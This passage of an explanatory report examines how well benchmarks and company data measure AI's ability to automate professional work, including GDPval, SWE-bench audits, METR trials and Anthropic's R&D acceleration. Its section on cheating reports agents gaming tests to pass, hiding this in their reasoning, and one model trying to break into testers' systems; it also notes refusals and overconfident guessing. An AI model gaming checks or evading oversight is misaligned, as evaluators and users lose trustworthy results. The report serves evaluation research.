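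Hinchcliffe calculates that the best score has doubled about every three months and warns against assuming this will continue. The score can double only once more before it reaches 100%, so the pace must slow. The projects that agents still fail may also be the hardest, or agents may fail them because of a single weakness, such as poor perception of music, that one better model could fix.

### Why were the February scores so far apart?

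In February, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on RLI. Both scores are the share of cases in which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, so the scoring rules can't explain much of the gap.

The length of RLI projects doesn't seem to explain the lower scores, although the average project takes about four times as long as a GDPval assignment and Brand and Burnham mention length as one reason. When the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, agents did no worse on the long ones, and if anything slightly better. It concluded that METR's time horizon, which works well for software, doesn't suit this kind of work. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a person who knows how can do quickly, yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

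A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, is also evidence against task length as the main explanation. Its tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers take about two hours, less than a third as long as GDPval's, yet the best model in February scored only 30%. The tasks were refined to make them harder for AI models, and agents had to find the right documents among files from unrelated projects. APEX-Agents uses a rubric, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of the other two benchmarks.

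The gap most likely comes from the kind of product the client wants. GDPval mostly asks for text, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can write directly or create with a short program. Many RLI projects require 3D models, animations or music, and the agent has to see or hear what is wrong with its draft. The agents' tools made these projects harder. Photoshop and some common design programs don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use free alternatives. In one early harness, agents made videos with a separate AI model that often garbled written text.

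If tools and vision were the main obstacles, a model with better vision should improve quickly without being much better at office work. The jump to 41.3% fits that explanation, since Anthropic lists vision among the improvements in Claude Fable 5.2. But nobody has published an analysis of which projects the new model passed, so the explanation remains a guess.

### One employer's own tasks

GDPval and RLI both use a stand-in for the customer. Epoch AI could avoid this by giving models its own staff's work and deciding whether it would accept the results. The idea began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who in February 2026 tried to get AI agents to do three real tasks, mostly from his own job. The agents failed all three, but Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade. Epoch AI published the experiment as an example of how to track AI's effect on actual jobs.

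The Epoch Automation Reports extend this to more of the organisation's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but neither produced anything that Hong and colleagues would have accepted from an employee.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis. They had more trouble inferring Epoch AI's preferences from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 received many samples of the group's graphics but still produced a chart so full of information that its message was hard to find. An Epoch AI designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart. Professionals often know what to leave out, which a client may not think to include in the brief.

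Basic charts, which Epoch AI has partly handed over to AI, are different because they require fewer decisions. The handover is stronger evidence of acceptable work than any score, since the employer now relies on the result. Dropping the task from the test also lowers the average score. If ten tasks average 65%, adding an eleventh with a score of 100% raises the average to 68%. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always make AI look somewhat worse than it is at the original set of tasks.

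The newer models Hong tested in November fell short too. That same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both statements can be true, because a spreadsheet may look just like one from a good accounting firm and still not answer the question a particular employer had in mind. Epoch AI's tasks are few and come from a single organisation that studies AI, so a company with more routine work might be able to hand more of it to the models.

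### Is 65% of a rubric most of the way?

In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment testing other AI models and report what it found. Such tests usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may produce, including its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra set the limit too low, and in 22% of the runs the models reached it before giving any answer. It then reported these blank answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

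The mistake would distort nearly everything that followed. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly when it can finish, but 22% of its runs are cut off at random and counted as wrong, its score falls to 47%. In practice, models that think longer before answering would have more of their runs cut off, so the most careful model in the study could come last.

This report could still score well on a rubric. For example, a rubric might have 20 equally weighted criteria, 13 of which cover things like working code, a sensible choice of questions, saved data and readable charts. The report would meet those 13 and fail the other seven, which depend on correct settings and sound conclusions, so it would score 65%.

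The experiment would have taken a researcher ten hours to do herself. Instead, she spends two hours reading the agent's report and working out why so many answers are blank, one hour correcting the budget and restarting the runs, and four hours redoing the analysis and rewriting the conclusions. The agent has saved her three hours, or 30%. If she doesn't notice the problem, the organisation may plan a larger study around a false result, which would be worse than having no report.

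These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Under a rubric, points on one criterion can make up for points lost on another, while an employer needs certain things to be right before anything else has value. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the models earn the easier points first. For instance, the models can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning one into an experiment that someone could run. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 likewise earned much more partial credit than their completion rates would suggest.

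Partial credit can also make AI look further from automation than it is. In the example, all seven failures come from one bad setting. A model that had learned to investigate blank answers might jump from 65% to 100%, and it might do the same on other experiments. So even when the average score rises slowly, several tasks may be one fault away from being acceptable. Readers can tell whether this is the case only if testers publish what went wrong in each task along with the score.

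### Which work should a benchmark sample?

On 1 November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx, a benchmark that deliberately leaves out most of the economy. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, finance and AI research. Fourteen companies that specialise in data for these fields helped create the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best model scored 12% at release. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

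Kan and colleagues argue that GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, are wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP or their place in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields. Many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the most expensive models, so someone who wants to track those models should look at work that customers will pay for. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate.

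This is a good argument if the goal is to compare the strongest models, but the broad approach of GDPval and Agents' Last Exam is more useful for estimating how much work AI could take over, even if a cheaper model could do many of the tasks. A town council, for example, would learn little from a chip designer's hardest problem about whether AI could handle its planning applications. An expensive model may also become affordable for everyday work in a year or two.

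Low scores on GDPx partly reflect grading rules and refusals, as well as the difficulty of the work. Its law and finance tasks give no partial credit by default, so a nearly complete contract review scores zero. The leading models also refuse some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI safety, or have safeguards that block them. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that excludes these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible, because a refusal is not evidence about a model's intelligence but makes the model less useful to a customer.

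GDPval's assignments aren't a representative sample of paid work either. There are 30 for every occupation, so in a simple average an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. GDPval also leaves out mainly physical occupations. To estimate the share of paid work that AI can do, testers would have to weight the results by the hours people spend on each kind of task, including the conversations and corrections that rarely appear in an assignment.

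## How much do agents achieve when organisations put them to work?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks worth two to four hours of human work without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. Google has published comparable data, and METR has tried to measure how much faster people work with AI. Nearly all this evidence comes from AI companies and programmers, who know the tools well and do much of their work in code, so other employers may benefit less from the same agents.

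### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

The estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own research staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the unassisted success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. One likely reason is that a failing training run leaves signs in its logs, while a fault in serving code may appear only when many people use the system at once.

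In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI explained that it had used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks researchers had delegated, and had grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI judge may also be too lenient, like the one that passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports shouldn't be compared directly.

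The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated, so it excludes those they kept for themselves. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced. However, tasks that agents can't finish alone can still succeed with human help. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, so more than 70% would have been completed with or without human help.

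OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate, so an agent that fails most full-day tasks when left alone could still meet it. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a human intern. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

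The researchers use their agents heavily. In October the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Neither number measures results, since an agent that fails five times costs more than one that succeeds on its first try.

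In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and interviewees also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. Attendance at office hours is better evidence. Several teams used to hold them to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

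### When does delegating save time?

Suppose a researcher has a task that would take her three hours. Instructing an agent takes her 10 minutes and checking its work takes 30. If the agent has failed, she discards the result and does the whole task herself. With a success rate of p, her expected time in minutes is

10 + 30 + (1 − p) × 180

At a 46% success rate, her expected time is 137 minutes, so delegating saves her 24% of the three hours. At 80%, it is 76 minutes, a saving of 58%. At the March rate of 23%, she would save less than 1%, because the agent must succeed about 22% of the time just to make up for the 40 minutes she spends instructing and checking it. On these assumptions, delegation went from saving almost no time to being clearly worthwhile in seven months.

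The average also doesn't show which tasks are worth delegating. She saves 57% on monitoring training runs, where the agent succeeds 79% of the time. On writing serving code, where it succeeds 25% of the time, she saves only 3% and might as well do the work herself.

The time saved depends just as much on how long checking takes. If she needs 90 minutes to check the work instead of 30, delegating at a 46% success rate takes her 10% longer than doing the task alone. If she skipped most of the checking, some failures would get through. Even a careful reviewer who misses one failure in ten would pass about five faulty results per 100 delegated tasks. The example is pessimistic in one way, because a failed attempt often contains something she can use, and a short correction may be enough to fix it.

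### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours looks very low beside METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours. Naam argues that METR's trend is badly misleading about real work, and that the gap between the two is growing. At 80% success, Naam's METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document on the model's abilities and limits. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario about superintelligence, are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

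Naam also compares the two companies' internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. An agent that completes 12 minutes of work four times out of five seems much less like a replacement for a researcher than one with a horizon of several days.

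As a rough check, the table shows METR's logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's published success rates for the two groups of tasks, assuming that tasks take 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

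The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes, although estimating it requires extending the curve far below two hours. But the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours, only about 12 times shorter than METR's. It doubled about every five months, faster than METR's average from 2019 to 2025, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's finding of slow growth therefore depends heavily on using the 80% horizon. An employer who needs reliable work has good reason to use it, but one who can easily discard failures may care more about the 50% horizon.

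One objection to Naam's comparison is that it relies on an unsuitable index. Naam estimates METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two models with the same score can be good at different things, and the conversion becomes less certain for models stronger than those METR has measured well. The estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success looks too high. METR's November result implies only about 5.4 hours at 80%, if the ratio between the two horizons hasn't changed since 2025. So the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably several times too large.

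The ratios of 33 and 41 are more reliable because they match each company's data with estimates for the same models. If the internal horizons are again 12 and 9 minutes, those estimates are about six and a half hours, not far from 5.4 hours. Matching the models also mostly answers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or analysing deleted data. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were like this, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and its true 80% horizon would be zero. Excluding those tasks and refitting the curve raises the October horizon from 16 minutes to 44, which is still only about a seventh of 5.4 hours. Employees also receive impossible requests, and good employees soon notice and say so.

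OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 simple repairs in March, and it completes 80. By October it can complete 95, so the team also gives it 100 vaguer tasks of the same length, and it completes 30. The overall success rate has fallen from 80% to 62.5%, even though the agent has improved at simple repairs. OpenAI reported in September that staff were delegating more high-level tasks, so this may have hidden some progress. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the model, if people learn which tasks agents fail at and stop delegating them. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without giving old and new models the same sample of tasks.

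The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. An experienced maintainer might take only 1.5 to 5.4 hours to do the work in METR's 27-hour horizon, and that range includes the 2.2 hours in the table. OpenAI says only that its estimates are the time a human would take. If that human is one of its own researchers, this difference alone could explain the gap at 50% success and most of the gap at 80%.

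Naam is therefore right that a company can't treat METR's time horizon as the number of hours of work its own staff could hand over to agents. The evidence that the trend is much slower in real work is weaker, because it covers a few months in which the tasks changed, and the slower trend disappears when measured at 50% success.

### Do people work faster with AI?

Success rates leave out the time people spend instructing the AI, checking its work and fixing it. An experiment can count this time by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. In METR's first trial, which used AI tools from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. These tools are now far out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions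 of their own speed.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

People no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Leaving out such tasks lowers the measured speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also had trouble reporting their time. *I was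 one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's account of the first trial, also describes holding back important or daunting tasks, so the 2025 result may have been affected too.

Respondents to a later survey (METR, 2026) reported that AI sped up their work by a median factor of 3, but raised its value by a smaller factor of 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to produce work that isn't much needed. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, but the contrast is some reason to doubt the self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

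Because some people refuse to work without AI, a pilot in November gave it to everyone. In the pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

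This experiment compares two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The task also suits agents well, because running the program immediately shows whether a change has helped. But 1.8 times is a large difference between two generations of model on the same work, and random assignment makes it better evidence than the surveys. If the result carries over to other tasks, estimates of AI's effect will be out of date within months.

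### How much faster is Anthropic?

A company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its employees do. If programmers write code twice as fast but still wait a week for an experiment to finish, the project may hardly move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates the effect on a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

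METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index covers well-specified tasks, where AI progress is fastest.

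METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. But this was not a controlled experiment, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI, and Anthropic's computing power and staff also changed.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, but it leaves readers with a benchmark trend, and they have to trust METR on the rest.

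Anthropic's public statements have also been more reassuring than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

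It is much less clear what a doubled pace implies about individual researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must be speeding them up far more than twofold. Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the algorithmic speedup. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the speedup at twelve times.

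Kwa (2026), also of METR, arrived at a much lower figure in July. The estimate starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because code written by AI may be longer than necessary and some of it is barely useful. Newer models may explain part of the difference from Cotra's ten, but the assumptions also explain a lot of it. Kwa cites a formula in which doubling overall progress requires researchers to work only 3.5 times as fast.

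Even researchers who worked ten times faster would still do part of the work themselves. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

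## How far can the scores be trusted?

A benchmark score can easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low, even without random variation. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. About 30% of the tasks in a leading programming benchmark were faulty, and many of those faults caused correct work to be marked as failing. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out, but checking this requires examining the tasks and the agents' attempts.

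### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. Its 500 bug reports come from 12 software projects, and its tests come from the original programmers' fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped select the problems, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause of the slow progress.

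Engineers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function name that was not in the bug report, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and models had to pass the tests for all three after receiving a description of only one.

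If no one can solve those 82 problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. The 82 problems alone make up 16.4% of it, and OpenAI's audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's problems.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. The bug reports and their official fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option that wasn't explicitly requested in the bug report, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, contamination raised its score by 6.2 points. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems. Each could reproduce parts of some official fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did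 so for one problem when given only its identification number.

Memorization and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that has memorized the official fix can pass a faulty test that a model with better programming skills might fail because it has never seen the fix. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

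The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but only about 512 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least about 75 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. The model may have passed other broken tasks by guessing or remembering a requirement that the instructions left out.

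### Would anyone use the code?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, may reject code that passes even a sound test. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified problems. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each repair. Even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, they would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests.

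The adjustment is necessary because reviewers disagree about what counts as good work. METR gave the maintainers 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average. Many of the models' rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

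The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's first draft a project could use, but much weaker evidence about what today's agents could deliver after a round of comments.

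In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) based a benchmark on the maintainers' standard. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided the criteria into blockers, which a repair must meet for them to accept it, and less important points such as readability. A repair that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

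One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning the program issues. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would reach it. The maintainer therefore treated this as a flaw that must be fixed before the code can be accepted.

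FrontierCode also requires agents to write tests for their own repairs. It checks that those tests fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't detect the bug.

Scores depend heavily on which tasks a report includes. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Its score on the easiest 50 was therefore about 87%.

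Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than the previous version. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5% to 26.3%. The gap between them grew from about 6 points to more than 16, so models with similar scores on an easier test can perform very differently on bigger jobs.

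Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score isn't the percentage of repairs that maintainers would accept, because a repair that clears every blocker can still earn less than full marks. The share that cleared every blocker must therefore be at least 49.1%. If those repairs averaged 85% of the available points, for example, the share would be about 58%.

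FrontierCode also has weaknesses. An AI model does some of the grading for code quality. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited the public benchmarks.

### When agents cheat

An agent cheats when it gets a passing result by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

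Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the other rates: 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer shouldn't read much into a difference of a few points, but the difference between 4% and 63% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

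These rates can't simply be subtracted from scores on other benchmarks, because some tests are easier to cheat on and not every attempt to cheat succeeds. Kouremetis (2026) measured the effect on scores directly in *Every Model Cheats*, auditing 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes were obtained by cheating, and excluding them lowered the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict instructions with explicit penalties reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them.

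Counting cheated passes as failures may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Of every 1,000 ordinary runs in Kouremetis's study, about 261 were honest passes, 154 were cheated passes and 585 were failures. The success rate is 26.1% if the cheated passes count as failures, 31% if they are left out, and 41.5% if they count as successes. The same choice mattered much more when METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because time horizons depend on a small number of long tasks.

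METR looks for cheating by searching run records by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs before changing any scores. Britain's AI Security Institute also combines an automatic monitor with human review. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time.

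Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating that its tool found in old test records, but it also warns that the tool may have missed some.

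Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to make detection more reliable by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks, so that a program can check whether an agent used one without relying on a reviewer's judgement. An agent may still find a shortcut that nobody planted.

### Does the model know when it doesn't know?

Most answer keys give a wrong answer and a blank the same mark, zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, also measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it didn't know. If W is the number of wrong answers and D is the number of questions the model declined to answer, the rate is

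W / (W + D)

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at the model's highest effort setting. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The formula leaves out the questions the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions. Model A gets more of them right but has a guessing rate of 59%, compared with 4% for model B.

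| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong | 236 | 20 |
| Declined | 164 | 480 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 4% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank model A first, with 60% of answers correct compared with 50% for model B. A is the right choice for someone who checks every answer, since it gives 100 more correct ones. If the answers go straight into a company's price lists or patient leaflets, A adds 236 errors, compared with 20 from B. A person can at least see the blanks and fill them in.

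A model should be less willing to guess when mistakes do more harm. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. If an unnoticed error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Training a model to maximise scores on tests without a penalty therefore teaches it to guess too readily for unsupervised work.

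The hallucination rate is useful only alongside the number of right answers, because a model could get 0% by declining every question it wasn't certain about, including many it would have answered correctly. The rate also comes from factual questions, and an agent that can look things up or run a test may behave differently.

### When scores are too low

Testers can also fail to bring out some of a model's abilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. A poor harness is one common cause, as the large differences between harnesses on desktop tasks showed. To reduce the problem, METR tries different harnesses on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish its work.

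A small budget can also lower a model's score. On First Proof's ten research problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two more in a harness that spent about 50 times as much. The higher score is more relevant to a company that would pay for the extra proofs, but it is too optimistic for someone who will use the model at its default settings. Lu and colleagues ran every model at each available level of reasoning effort and reported the score from its best level, so their scores may also be higher than an ordinary user would get.

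Faulty tasks also lower scores, and they can lead models to try to cheat. AISI once set up a cybersecurity task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually tried to get into AISI's own test systems. It did no damage.

Finally, the results may not include the strongest models. METR warns against assuming that its published time horizons cover all of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and in May METR had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although both were already public. AI companies also have models that outsiders can't use, such as the one that produced OpenAI's October mathematics results. Public scores therefore understate what the leading companies can do. This matters a lot for forecasts but less for employers, who can use only the models on sale.

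### What to check before relying on a score

- What counts as success: partial credit, a passed test, or approval by someone who would use the work?
- Which model, harness, effort setting and budget produced the score, and will the buyer use the same ones?
- Could the model have seen the tasks or their solutions in training?
- Has anyone audited the tasks, including the ones that models pass?
- Did people look for cheating in the records, and how did they score the runs where they found it?
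- How many answers were wrong, as opposed to missing?
- Who ran the test, and did the model's developer have a say in what they published?

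## What do predictions of full job automation claim, and what would they need?

Predictions about AI and office work often sound alike, but some are about tasks and others are about jobs, AI research or "virtually all" work. AI could take over most tasks without eliminating any jobs, and even an AI that could do every job would replace nobody until employers used it.

### Who predicted what?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about jobs in May 2025. He warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. He did not say how likely this was.

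Fortune (2026) reported in February that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him on the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. He predicts that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027.

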